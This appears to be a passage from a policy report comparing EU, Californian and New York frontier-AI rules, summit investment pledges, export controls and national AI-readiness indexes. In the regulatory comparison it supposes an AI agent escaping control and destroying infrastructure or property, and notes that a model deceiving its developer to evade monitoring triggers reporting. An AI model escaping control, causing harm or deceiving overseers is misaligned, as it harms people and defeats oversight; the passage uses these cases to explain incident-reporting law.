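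The first major result is EN 18286, on quality management for providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement. Europe did not simply reuse ISO/IEC 42001, because that standard mostly covers how an organisation manages AI for its own purposes, whereas the AI Act regulates the risks that products pose to people's health, safety or rights. Documents prepared for ISO certification can be useful, but the certificate does not give a company the presumption of conformity.

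EN 18286 went out for public comment on 30 October 2025. A week earlier, CEN and CENELEC had announced in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) that, as an exceptional measure, the final vote on a draft could be skipped if members supported it at the comment stage, with any comments left for the next version. Members seem to have held the final vote on EN 18286 anyway, since CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence*, shows that one closed on 11 June 2026. The Commission listed the standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

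Several other important standards are still drafts. The dates below come from CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and its catalogue entries for *prEN 18229-1* and *prEN 18282*.

| Standard | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Managing AI in an organisation | Published December 2023 |
| EN 18286 | Quality management for high-risk AI | Adopted July 2026, listed October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Sent for comment May 2026 |
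| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Sent for comment May 2026, publication planned for January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Keeping logs of what AI systems do | Sent for comment May 2026, publication planned for May 2027 |

Luxembourg's Portail Qualité counts 18 published documents from the European AI committee and 35 in progress. The first figure somewhat overstates the committee's progress, because three of the five major publications the portal lists are technical reports, which set no requirements.

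Most of the AI Act's high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, when companies would have had few standards to follow. A law postponing these duties came into force six days before that date, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Campaigners also complained to the European Ombudsman about the transparency of the standards bodies and the range of experts on the AI committee. Company employees can usually spend more time on this work than charity staff can, so a faster standards process may give companies even more influence.

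EN 18286 is not designed for the severe risks of frontier models. The EU covers these through the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Signing is voluntary, and developers can show that they comply with the law in other ways.

### One developer under three sets of rules

The table compares the main duties of a large American developer whose model is available in Europe, California and New York. It covers the EU rules, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Legislature. The EU incident deadlines are those in the code of practice, as set out in *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the American think tank CSIS. The AI Act itself only requires a report "without undue delay".

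| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Models covered | From 10²⁵ training calculations, or by official designation | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁶, if developed, deployed or operating in the state |
| Who needs a framework | Developers of any size | Those with annual revenue above $500 million | Same as California |
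| Publication | Framework goes to the regulator, with a public summary where needed to manage risk | Public, with redactions allowed | Same as California |
| Incident deadline | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

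Suppose the developer learns on a Monday morning that one of its AI agents escaped its control, permanently damaged a power station and caused a worker's death, but that the danger has passed. Under the EU code, a report would be due by Wednesday because the agent damaged critical infrastructure. New York's deadline would be Thursday morning, and California's would be the Tuesday 15 days later. If the agent were still endangering lives, both states would require the developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

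If the agent instead destroyed $200 million of a customer's property and hurt nobody, the EU rules would probably still require a report, because they cover serious harm to property. The state laws probably would not. They require a report for a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and otherwise only for harm on the scale of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows a higher risk of catastrophe.

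One investigation could supply most of the evidence for all three reports. California and New York ask for the same four things: the incident's date, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The EU published its own template in November 2025. The developer would still have to send separate reports to three offices on three schedules, so the rules are partly interoperable but provide no mutual recognition.

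The penalties are much further apart. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum penalty is $300 million in the EU, compared with $1 million per violation in California. In both states, smaller frontier developers too must report incidents, but the main penalty clauses cover only developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

The difference in which models are covered may matter even more. CSIS cites outside estimates from May 2026 that only three models, made by OpenAI and xAI, had used more than 10²⁶ calculations in training, and about fifteen more had used between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. These estimates are uncertain because developers rarely publish this number. Anthropic made none of the three models but still published a framework for the California law, so the law may influence companies other than OpenAI and xAI.

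### Which duties resemble the forums' promises?

The state laws' rules on frameworks follow the Seoul commitments quite closely. Developers must describe their thresholds for dangerous capabilities, their safeguards and their use of outside testers. The companies at Seoul also promised to explain changes to their frameworks, and both states now require developers to publish a justification within 30 days of an important change.

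The duties to report on new models, report incidents and protect model weights are closer to the Hiroshima code than to the Seoul commitments, which had no equivalent duty to report incidents to a government.

Neither state law includes the most demanding Seoul promise, which is not to develop or deploy a model whose risks stay intolerable. Both states can fine a large developer for breaking the developer's own framework, so a promise to stop is enforceable if the company puts one in its framework. The EU code goes further, because its signatories agree to proceed with a model only if they judge the risks acceptable by their own criteria.

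### Did the forums cause the resemblance?

California's drafting record contains little evidence that the forums directly shaped SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists the bill's sources of inspiration as an earlier California bill, the EU AI Act and a report by an expert group. It doesn't mention the Seoul commitments or the Hiroshima Process, but it relies on the *International AI Safety Report* for much of its account of the risks. This reliance is fairly good evidence that a summit project informed legislators, but not that it determined what they required.

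The earlier bill, SB 1047, also weakens the case that Seoul influenced California's rules. Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, three months before the summit, and it would already have required developers to have safety protocols. The governor vetoed it that September and commissioned the expert group, whose recommendations appear in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025).

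There is much stronger evidence that lawmakers copied one another. New York's list of what a framework must cover has the same ten topics as California's, in the same order and mostly the same words. New York differs slightly by requiring developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the state also adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold and cut its maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

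Legislators in both states also wrote, in nearly identical findings, that major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them disclosed enough. Anthropic told the California committee that SB 53 would formalise what it and other leading companies already did. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, because a law based on its own practice would require it to change little and would bind its competitors.

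The Seoul summit could still have influenced the state laws indirectly. The frameworks that companies published for its deadline probably made it easier for legislators to treat such documents as normal. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose frameworks were among the best known, had published theirs before the summit. Without Seoul, California might well have passed a similar law, although more companies would have had to write a framework from scratch.

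CSIS attributes the resemblance to "coevolution", in which the same companies, researchers and campaigners shaped several sets of rules at once. Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported SB 1047, helped lead work on the EU code and chairs the *International AI Safety Report*. Rishi Bommasani worked on both the EU code and the California report. The summits were among many places where people like them could meet.

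In Europe, officials must consider "international approaches" when preparing codes of practice under the AI Act, which doesn't name any. The clearest reference to an international body is in draft guidance on reporting incidents involving high-risk AI systems, where the Commission aimed to follow the OECD's reporting framework "wherever possible", according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*. This guidance does not cover frontier models. The OECD designed the new Hiroshima questionnaire to fit other approaches to risk management, but a completed questionnaire cannot replace the filings required under any of the three sets of rules.

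### How similar should the rules be?

Similar rules across countries save developers money and make their evidence easier to compare. If every developer classified incidents the same way, a regulator in a small country could learn from reports filed elsewhere. Similar rules also make it harder for a company to show each government only its most flattering results.

Different rules can reflect different values. The EU code covers large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, while the state laws focus on mass casualties and very large financial losses. European voters may reasonably want protections that Californian legislators left out.

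Differences between rules also let governments learn from one another. California and New York require developers only to disclose how they use outside assessors, but Illinois will require independent audits. In a few years, researchers could compare the states to see whether audits find problems that disclosure misses.

Copying can also spread a mistake. The California Chamber of Commerce and two other business groups objected to SB 53's revenue threshold because a small developer can build a dangerous model, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek. The groups wanted lighter duties generally, but the state's own expert group had given a similar warning on this point. New York then adopted the same threshold. A developer with a very dangerous model and $400 million in revenue would therefore not need a safety framework in either state, although the EU rules would cover it.

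Test methods, incident categories and reporting forms are the best candidates for common rules because they cost a lot to duplicate and involve fewer political choices. Governments have more reason to differ over which companies to cover and how much risk to accept. The international network of institutes has made a start on test methods with its shared guidance.

By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state's definition of a frontier model, and it must take into account similar thresholds in international standards. The governments that met in Seoul did not finish their work on risk thresholds, which could have given the department an international threshold to consider.

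## Do the forums coordinate industrial policy?

Most industrial policy at the AI summits has consisted of the host presenting plans to invest in its own country. On 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened, Emmanuel Macron announced that investors would put €109 billion into AI in France, which no other government had to agree to. Governments have pooled far less public money through the summits and the G7, and they have agreed on almost no rules about subsidies, exports or access to chips.

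### Three activities on one stage

- Announcing private investment: a company says what it will build, and the host shares the credit. This needs no coordination between governments.
- Pooling public resources: governments pay into a common fund or computing centre, so they have to agree on who pays, who hosts it and who may use it.
- Agreeing on rules: governments limit the subsidies they offer, or promise not to cut one another off from chips or models.

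Shared limits on subsidies might help governments that compete for the same investment. Suppose a company could build a data centre equally well in either of two countries, and the project is worth €300 million in taxes and other benefits to the country that gets it. Each government has a reason to outbid the other until the subsidy approaches €300 million, which leaves nearly all the benefit with the company. If both agreed to offer at most €50 million, the winner would keep at least €250 million. The agreement would fail if a third country offered more.

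France openly sought investors at the Paris summit. Business France, the national investment agency, prepared a brochure for the summit, *Make France an AI Powerhouse* (2025), which advertised 35 sites for data centres. It also listed a tax rebate of €10.50 per megawatt-hour for large data centres and a discount of €5.70 per megawatt-hour on network fees, both with conditions. A one-gigawatt data centre that ran at full power all year and qualified for both would save about €142 million a year.

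### What was in the €109 billion?

Companies and foreign funds were to supply most of the money "over the coming years", with no common end date. Stargardter listed the main pledges for Reuters on the day of the announcement, and several were not new.

| Investor | Pledge | What was already planned |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Up to €50 billion | The two governments had announced a partnership on 6 February |
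| Brookfield, a Canadian asset manager | €20 billion | The company had revealed the plan before the summit |
| Fluidstack, a cloud company | €10 billion | Only a memorandum of understanding with the government |
| Digital Realty | Up to €6 billion | An expansion around Paris and in Marseille |
| Amazon | More than €1.2 billion | Amazon had pledged it in May 2024 |
| Equinix | €630 million | Part of a €750 million plan |

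SiliconANGLE's *France announces €109B investment to boost AI ecosystem* (2025) puts the Emirati pledge at €30 billion to €50 billion, so that pledge alone makes the total uncertain by €20 billion. If Macron counted €50 billion, using €30 billion instead would reduce his total to €89 billion. Brookfield's money covers five years, according to Monaco Life's *Macron’s AI push*, while Amazon's is part of a plan that runs until 2031.

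The pledges also cover different things. The blogger humangeneralintelligence noted in *France and the EU announced big AI investments* that the Emirati and Fluidstack projects aimed for computing centres of similar size, although the Emirati project could cost five times as much. This may be partly because Fluidstack's €10 billion covered only an initial phase. A total that combines full costs with first instalments is hard to compare with other totals.

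### What has France built since?

The French government has published figures on sites and electricity, which are more useful than the pledges but do not show how much investors have spent. By January 2026 it had found 63 suitable sites, 26 of which had a developer, according to *Rencontres des Centres de données* (2026) by the Ministère chargé de l'Intelligence artificielle et du Numérique. Developers wanted 28.6 gigawatts of power, and had both a site and a grid connection commitment for 5.8 gigawatts, about a fifth of that.

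France probably can't supply the rest soon. Running at full power, 28.6 gigawatts of data centres would use about 250 terawatt-hours a year, nearly three times the surplus electricity that France exported in 2024. Even at half power, they would use more than that surplus. Many of the projects are therefore competing with one another for electricity, and some will presumably never be built.

One large pledge has already failed. Fluidstack was to open its supercomputer in 2026, but in March it abandoned the planned site at Bosquel in northern France after winning larger contracts in the United States, according to The Energy Mag's *Fluidstack Abandons $11B France AI Data Center Projects, Pivoting to US expansion* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The company also left a second French project involving Mistral. The local authorities reopened the Bosquel site to other bidders, so a data centre may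 still be built there.

The Emirati pledge has gone further. Its main project is Campus IA, a €50 billion group of data centres at Fouju, near Paris. The Emirati fund MGX is paying for it together with France's state investment bank, Mistral and Nvidia (Terra Daily, *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears*), so some of the €50 billion is presumably French or American. In January 2026 the grid operator RTE agreed to supply 240 megawatts by the end of 2027 and 700 before the end of 2029 (RTE 2026). In June the developers hired the construction company Eiffage to build a substation and shared infrastructure for just over €120 million (Pattanaik 2026, *Eiffage wins $140m contract to build power substation for Campus AI site*), about a quarter of one percent of the announced cost.

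The developers received their building permit for the first phase on 28 August. *Calendrier du projet Campus IA* (2026), a timeline from the local authority, Brie des Rivières et Châteaux, gives September as the start of construction and early 2028 as the expected opening of the first three data centres. Opponents could still delay the work. Residents worry about noise and disruption during construction, and an environmental group objects to the 613 backup generators. By October the campus faced six legal challenges, according to Blot's *Réduire l'empreinte environnementale et climatique d'un méga centre de données*.

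Smaller projects may be finished sooner. NVIDIA, which has a financial interest because it sells the chips, reports that Mistral is building a 44-megawatt data centre in France.

### Did France need an AI summit to attract the money?

France collects similar pledges every year at Choose France, a business event separate from the AI summit series. In June 2026 investors there promised €93 billion for 71 projects, most of it for AI and data centres, according to Reuters' *Factbox-Major investment pledges at Choose France summit*. Brookfield raised its AI plan from €20 billion to €30 billion, so adding its Paris and Choose France figures would count €20 billion twice.

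*France attracted over EUR110 billion in AI and data center pledges* (Chang, 2026) gives a larger figure for AI alone than the government gave for all 71 projects. The difference probably comes from how each counted the pledge by the Japanese investor SoftBank, which committed €45 billion to a first phase and up to €75 billion in total. The AI pledges that Reuters lists add up to about €111.5 billion with SoftBank's full amount, but €81.5 billion with only its first phase, which is within the government's total.

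The AI summit may still have helped attract investment by bringing more than 1,000 participants to Paris, including several dozen heads of state, which CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit* considers useful. But Choose France raised a comparable sum without any declaration on AI. *France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch* (Stanciuc, 2026) stresses that Macron does not control most of this money, and Fluidstack's departure shows how quickly an investor can take it elsewhere.

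### Europe's €200 billion and the gigafactories

On the second day of the Paris summit, Ursula von der Leyen launched InvestAI, a plan to "mobilise" €200 billion for AI in the EU. More than 60 companies and investors separately pledged about €150 billion of this, and the European Commission's plan added €50 billion, according to CSIS. The Commission's first contributions were to come from existing EU programs for research and digital technology, according to its *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025).

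InvestAI includes an attempt to pool public resources. The EU wants to build "gigafactories", computing centres with around 100,000 advanced AI chips each, where companies and scientists from across the EU could train very large models. The Commission first planned four, with a €20 billion fund, and raised the number to seven after strong interest from bidders.

The EU opened bidding for seven AI gigafactories on 30 July 2026, more than 17 months after the Paris announcement. The EU and its member states are to provide about €10 billion and private investors another €20 billion, but only about €1 billion had been committed when bidding opened, according to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026). The Commission wants the sites running by mid-2028, according to *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (Euronews, 2026).

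If the gigafactories succeed, they will be the strongest example of shared industrial policy connected to a summit, but the Paris summit was little more than a place to announce them. The EU already had a budget, a civil service and procedures for dividing money among its members. Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom have no part in these arrangements, although they take part in the G7 alongside the EU.

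### What is Current AI?

Current AI, a foundation launched in Paris, is a smaller but clearer case of pooling money through the summits. It supports AI in the public interest, such as open datasets and tools for languages that large companies neglect. It started with $400 million from the French government, philanthropic foundations and companies, and hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years. The initial $400 million was less than 0.5% of the €109 billion Macron announced the same week.

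A year later, Current AI and Bhashini, an Indian government language program, demonstrated a prototype handheld device at the New Delhi summit. It recognises objects and answers spoken questions about them in several languages, and its open design lets other developers improve it. The result is modest for a foundation of that size, but it came from cooperation that crossed borders and continued from one summit to the next.

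### How much did investors promise in New Delhi?

Reported totals for pledges at the New Delhi summit of February 2026 range from $200 billion to over $250 billion. Nolan reported that India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, expected more than $200 billion to arrive within two years. The two largest pledges, both from Indian conglomerates, run for much longer than two years.

| Company | Pledge | Period | Average per year | Two years at that rate |
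|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance | $110 billion | Seven years | $15.7 billion | $31.4 billion |
| Adani | $100 billion | To 2035, counted as ten years | $10 billion | $20 billion |
| Both | $210 billion | | $25.7 billion | $51.4 billion |

The two pledges add up to $210 billion, enough alone to reach the minister's total. But if the companies spent at an even pace, they would invest only about $51 billion in two years, and other investors would have to supply almost $150 billion. The other investors' announcements fall far short of that. Microsoft said it was on course to invest $50 billion by 2030, but that figure covers the whole Global South and builds on $17.5 billion it had promised India the year before. The minister's total probably includes long-term pledges in full, as if they would all be spent in two years.

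As a rough check on progress, Reliance would have spent about $12 billion on its AI plan by early December 2026 if it spent at an even pace. It could reasonably have spent less, because large projects often start slowly, but it would then have to spend more than the average of $15.7 billion a year later. Its accounts will be easier to interpret if they separate AI from the group's other investment in telecoms and energy.

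The Indian government had already made more than 38,000 AI chips available through a national program, and it announced 20,000 more at the summit. These chips expand India's public computing capacity but do not create a shared facility for the countries that signed the declaration.

Some policymakers told Nolan that the summit felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic gathering. That may be fine for a host that wants investment, and it becomes a problem only if governments present the investment as evidence of international cooperation.

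### Has the G7's adoption roadmap produced joint results?

At Kananaskis in June 2025, G7 leaders turned to the use of AI by small companies, which often lack the staff and computing power to adopt it. Their AI Adoption Roadmap, attached to the G7 statement on AI, has four parts:

- Keep supporting national programs that give small companies access to computing, training and advice.
- Write a common blueprint with the OECD, containing policy options and examples of successful use.
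- Expand exchanges of students and skilled workers between G7 countries.
- Publish a toolkit for companies that use AI, and raise awareness of the Hiroshima reporting framework.

In the main statement, the leaders "commit" to publishing the blueprint, but in the roadmap they only "intend to deliver" it. Neither text contains a budget, and the roadmap has no deadlines. The leaders also promised to "sustain" investment in adoption programs, which mostly means continuing what their governments were already doing.

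The revised reporting framework, which several small companies have already used, is the clearest evidence that G7 members delivered part of the roadmap together. The evidence for other parts is harder to interpret. The G7 Research Group gave members a high score for keeping their digital promises from Kananaskis, but all eight governments could have scored well by running separate training programs without working together.

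The leaders also planned a network of officials, called GAIN, to build a catalogue of AI tools that G7 governments could share. The catalogue could directly reduce duplication. If Canada paid for a tool that sorts permit applications, Italy could adapt it instead of commissioning another. Good evidence that the network works would be a tool that one government built and another now uses, with an estimate of what the second saved.

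Carrying out the whole roadmap would still leave governments to decide where to build data centres, how much to subsidise them and who gets scarce chips. Bitter points out that EU, French and British programs aim to reduce dependence on the United States. G7 members are therefore cooperating on the use of AI while building much of their capacity separately.

### Who decides on exports?

Governments make the decisions that most affect the supply of AI chips and models without going through the summits or the G7. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2025, four weeks before the Paris summit, it published a rule that would have limited sales to most other countries too. The rule exempted 18 partners, including the other six G7 members, but not India or Switzerland, the next two countries chosen to host an AI summit. A new US administration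 withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply. The United States did not need any forum's agreement to issue or withdraw the rule, or to issue the order that cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies in October 2026. The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not access through a website or app, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The US order treated access itself as an export, so a company in a third country could lose access to an American model because sending it prompts counted as an export. The Chinese draft would not restrict the same use of a Chinese model.

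Governments could reach an agreement on exports without settling the rivalry between the two countries. They could begin with a common definition of an export, but the New Delhi declaration doesn't contain one. The summit's charter on access to AI resources comes closest to a shared approach, but it is voluntary and only 22 countries and international institutions supported it.

During the New Delhi summit, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance that works to secure chip supplies. Its other members include Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Israel. The summit was a convenient occasion for India and the United States to do this, but the alliance has its own membership and aims to counter China, which had also endorsed the summit's declaration.

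### Do summits reduce duplication and supply risk?

The summits have done little to reduce duplication as countries build AI capacity. Host countries compete for the same investors, who can promise money in several countries before deciding where to spend it. EU law limits the subsidies that member states may offer, but neither the summits nor the G7 has a comparable rule for AI. France therefore has to consider EU law when it bids against Germany, while American states and Gulf governments can make offers without those limits.

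Duplication isn't always wasteful, though. Two half-empty data centres are a poor use of money, but a second busy one gives customers somewhere to go if the first fails or its host government cuts off their access. Governments would need to know how much capacity others are building, and for whom, to tell these cases apart. They could publish this in a common format at each summit, listing money spent, power connected and chips installed. That would be much cheaper than a joint fund and would make it harder to announce the same investment twice.

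Supply risk is harder to reduce because many of the new data centres depend on the same American chips, and Stan expects the EU gigafactories to use them too. Seven new sites would protect European developers against a lack of computing capacity, but a chip shortage or a new US export rule could affect all seven at once. To reduce that risk, Europe would need other suppliers or firm promises from the United States.

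### Can competition still spread capacity?

There is a reasonable case for letting hosts compete. The United States and China control about 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to Nolan. Left to themselves, investors might well keep building there. France has offered land, low-carbon electricity and faster grid connections without waiting for dozens of governments to agree on a plan, and at least some projects have moved from announcement to permits and contracts. Other countries can copy the useful parts, such as preparing sites and power lines before a developer arrives.

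Competition can also help local developers. Mistral has reserved up to 200 megawatts of capacity with the developers of Campus IA. If it runs its own models there, a US order against an American model would not stop them, and chips already installed in France would probably keep working even if deliveries stopped. At the New Delhi summit, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that every organisation that relies on AI needs access to the "turn-on and turn-off button". Campus IA could give Mistral some of that control, although it would still depend on foreign investors and chips.

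But competition spreads capacity mainly to places that already have advantages, such as spare electricity. France exported 89 terawatt-hours more electricity than it imported in 2024, enough to run about ten one-gigawatt data centres at full power. A country with frequent power cuts can't make up for them with a tax rebate, and bidding against richer countries could use up money it needs for its power grid.

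## How does national readiness affect what a country gains from these forums?

Forty-five of the 50 countries that Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) rank as most ready for AI endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Only five of the 50 they rank lowest did: The Gambia, Guyana, Mozambique, Myanmar and Suriname. The countries with the least capacity to use or govern AI are mostly missing from the summit series' widest agreement, even though access for poorer countries was the agreement's first theme. Those that do join often gain less from what the forums produce, because guidance and shared tools are of little use without staff and computers at home.

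### What do readiness indexes measure?

National readiness covers a country's infrastructure, skills, data, laws and institutions. Researchers can't measure all this directly, so they put indicators on a common scale and combine them into a score. Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) separates indexes of economic and technical capacity from those that focus on ethics and democratic values.

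The ranking by Iida and colleagues is the *Government AI Readiness Index 2025* from the consultancy Oxford Insights. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) also has an index of how prepared economies are to adopt AI. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, offers governments a detailed assessment instead of a ranking.

| | Oxford Insights | IMF | UNESCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How far can a government harness AI to benefit the public? | How prepared is an economy to adopt AI? | What does a country need in order to follow UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics? |
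| Indicators | 69, in six groups | Nearly 30, in four groups | Questions about law, society, the economy, science and technology |
| Coverage | 195 countries | 174 countries | One country at a time |
| Date | January 2026 | Data as of 2023 | Varies by country |
| Recent result | United States first, India 27th | Average of 0.68 for advanced economies, 0.32 for low-income countries | Kazakhstan began its assessment in May 2026 |

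The indicators in the IMF's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)* mostly cover the wider economy. They include fixed telephone lines, postal reliability, science graduates and import tariffs, but not AI chips or data centres. Some come from opinion surveys, so the IMF advises governments to use the scores to find weaknesses, not to rank countries. The averages in the table come from Vota's *AI Preparedness Index Shows Global South Is Not Ready* (2026), which puts emerging markets in between, at 0.46. Singapore, the United States, Denmark and the Netherlands scored highest, according to Export Finance Australia's *Advanced economies lead the way in AI preparedness*.

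The IMF scores each indicator by how far a country is from the worst performer, as a share of the gap between worst and best. Suppose broadband subscriptions per 100 people range from 0 in the lowest country to 50 in the highest. A country with 20 scores 20/50, or 0.4. If the highest country then reaches 60, the country with 20 drops to 0.33, even though its own figure hasn't changed. A country's score can therefore fall because other countries improved faster.

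The UNESCO assessment shows a government the gaps in its readiness. This is probably more useful than a ranking to an official who has to decide what to fix first, though less useful to journalists who want to compare countries.

### How do weights decide a country's rank?

Suppose country X scores 80 for infrastructure, 60 for skills and 40 for governance, while country Y scores 50, 60 and 70. The table shows their overall scores under three sets of weights. Where one subject gets half the weight, the other two get a quarter each.

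| | Equal weights | Half for governance | Half for infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country X | 60 | 55 | 65 |
| Country Y | 60 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

X leads if the researchers give most weight to computers and networks, and Y leads if they give more weight to laws and institutions, though neither country changes between the columns. Both choices are defensible, so a rank partly reflects a judgement about what a country needs.

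The same thing happens in the Oxford Insights index. Denmark ranks 11th and China 8th, but a simple average of the six published group scores would put Denmark 5th and China 12th, so the groups evidently don't count equally. China does better on infrastructure and its AI industry, while Denmark is far ahead on the use of AI in public services. Iida and colleagues think that even 8th place is too low for China, because outsiders can see so little of what its government does.

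Weights matter less when a country is strong or weak at everything. The IMF also combined its indicators using a different statistical method and got equivalent results.

Errors can also change a country's rank. Oxford Insights published its index in December 2025 with incorrect scores and replaced it in January. *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (Cruz, 2025) reported that the country had climbed seven places to 49th. The corrected edition ranks it 43rd, another six places higher. Oxford Insights had also just broadened the index, which until then was about AI in public services. This change may partly explain China's rise from 23rd to 8th in one year.

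The scores for each group are more informative than the ranks. India, Kazakhstan and Kenya all endorsed the New Delhi declaration, but their strengths are quite different.

| Group of indicators | India (27th) | Kazakhstan (58th) | Kenya (68th) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy capacity | 96 | 88 | 69 |
| AI infrastructure | 63 | 54 | 39 |
| Governance | 64 | 65 | 71 |
| Use in the public sector | 79 | 74 | 62 |
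| AI industry and skills | 55 | 40 | 35 |
| Resilience | 59 | 37 | 71 |

Kenya ranks lowest of the three but scores highest on governance and on resilience, which includes preparing for AI's risks. Its main weaknesses are computing infrastructure and the size of its AI industry. A shared set of principles would add little to what Kenya already has, whereas access to computers could help a great deal.

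### What does a country need in order to take part?

A government first needs people to send. According to India's Press Information Bureau, more than 100 countries engaged with the New Delhi summit through its seven working groups, but engaging could mean helping to chair a group or joining one video call. A ministry with two AI specialists can't follow seven groups properly, especially when the G7, the G20 and the UN hold their own meetings on the same subjects. South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) argues that these overlapping agendas have pushed developing countries' priorities aside. South Centre is an organisation of developing countries, so this is also its members' complaint.

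The specialists also need instructions. Fewer than a third of developing countries have an AI strategy, according to eTrade for all's summary of a 2025 report by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. A delegate from a country without a strategy may have no agreed national position to defend when another government proposes a change to the text.

A country needs a laboratory to test AI models. Apart from the EU, the international network of institutes has nine members, and eight of them rank in the top 14 of the Oxford Insights index. Kenya is the exception, and other members' institutes ran the models in the network's joint tests. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) point out in *For People, Planet, and Progress* that evaluating models is expensive and mostly confined to large companies and state-backed institutes. They suggest that Switzerland use its summit to discuss a shared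 scientific body, modelled on CERN, that would audit models for everyone. Such a body could spare a small country the cost of a laboratory, but the country would still need officials who can interpret the results and act on them.

Technical standards need regulators who can apply them. Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, warned in October 2025 that most countries lack the regulatory and ethical structures for AI (Seow, 2025, *How the IMF used research to reveal weak AI ethics*). In sub-Saharan Africa, Iida and colleagues found 14 countries developing ethical principles for AI, but only Namibia had published guidelines. Thirteen had promised in their strategies to monitor risks, and four of these had set out a detailed method. A regulator without a method could adopt an international one, which is a good reason to share them, but it would still have to train people to apply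 it.

Finally, most shared AI tools need computing power. Ethiopia, another endorser of the New Delhi declaration, set aside 1.13 billion birr for AI, about $7.7 million. According to The Astana Times' *South and Central Asia Steps Up AI Readiness*, India has committed nearly $1.3 billion to AI infrastructure over five years. That is roughly 170 times as much, and although the two budgets may cover different things and periods, those differences can't explain much of so large a gap. Ethiopian hospitals or schools could download an open model for free, but they would need chips, electricity and engineers to run it for millions of people.

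Countries that can't build their own AI systems have to use ones built elsewhere. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes a difficult choice between proprietary American systems and Chinese models that anyone can download. It argues that this dependence leaves countries with less say over standards and governance. This is plausible, because delegations that have built and tested models can propose detailed wording, while the others mostly react to it.

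### Which countries are absent?

A 2024 UN report found that 118 countries were party to none of the main international AI governance initiatives of recent years, while seven were party to all of them, according to UN Geneva (2025). The report counted seven initiatives outside the UN, including the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul ministers' statement and a G7 ministers' statement. Only G7 countries could be party to the G7 statement, so no other country could have joined all seven. The figure of 118 is more informative, and most of those countries are in the Global South.

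The figure of 118 UN members that had joined nothing is now out of date. The other 75 of the UN's 193 members had joined something, and 90 countries have now endorsed the New Delhi declaration, so at least 15 of the 118 must have endorsed it. The remaining 103 UN members did not. Endorsement was less common in Africa, at 12 of 54 countries, than elsewhere, at 78 of 139.

Low readiness can't explain every absence. South Africa ranks 65th and Nigeria 70th, close to Kenya, and both had signed the Paris statement a year earlier. Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam are also absent, though all three rank in the top 50. Some governments may have disliked the text or not got round to approving it. At the bottom of the index, in countries such as Afghanistan, South Sudan and Yemen, war and weak government probably explain both the low scores and the absences.

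It is also easier to give a country a seat at a forum than the capacity to use it. In July 2026, the UN's dialogue in Geneva became the first international AI forum to seat all 193 member states, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. A few weeks earlier, France had included Kenya, Egypt, India, Brazil and South Korea in the G7's discussions. At Évian, Kenya and South Korea both supported a statement in which the G7 (2026) promised to promote resilient digital infrastructure, among other development aims. South Korea ranks 5th for readiness and already has this infrastructure, so its companies might build it abroad, while Kenya needs someone to pay for it at home.

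### What did New Delhi offer poorer countries?

The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI is the most ambitious of India's access initiatives. Its supporters want to widen access to the basic resources of AI, encourage innovation that suits local needs and make national AI systems more resilient. The Charter is voluntary, so supporters can interpret these aims as they like.

Singh and colleagues later counted 25 countries and organisations as supporters, up from 22 at the end of the summit but still about a quarter of the number that endorsed the declaration. In the declaration, governments set no budget for the Charter and did not specify who would supply computing time, to whom or at what price. By late 2026 no country appears to have received chips, data or money through it.

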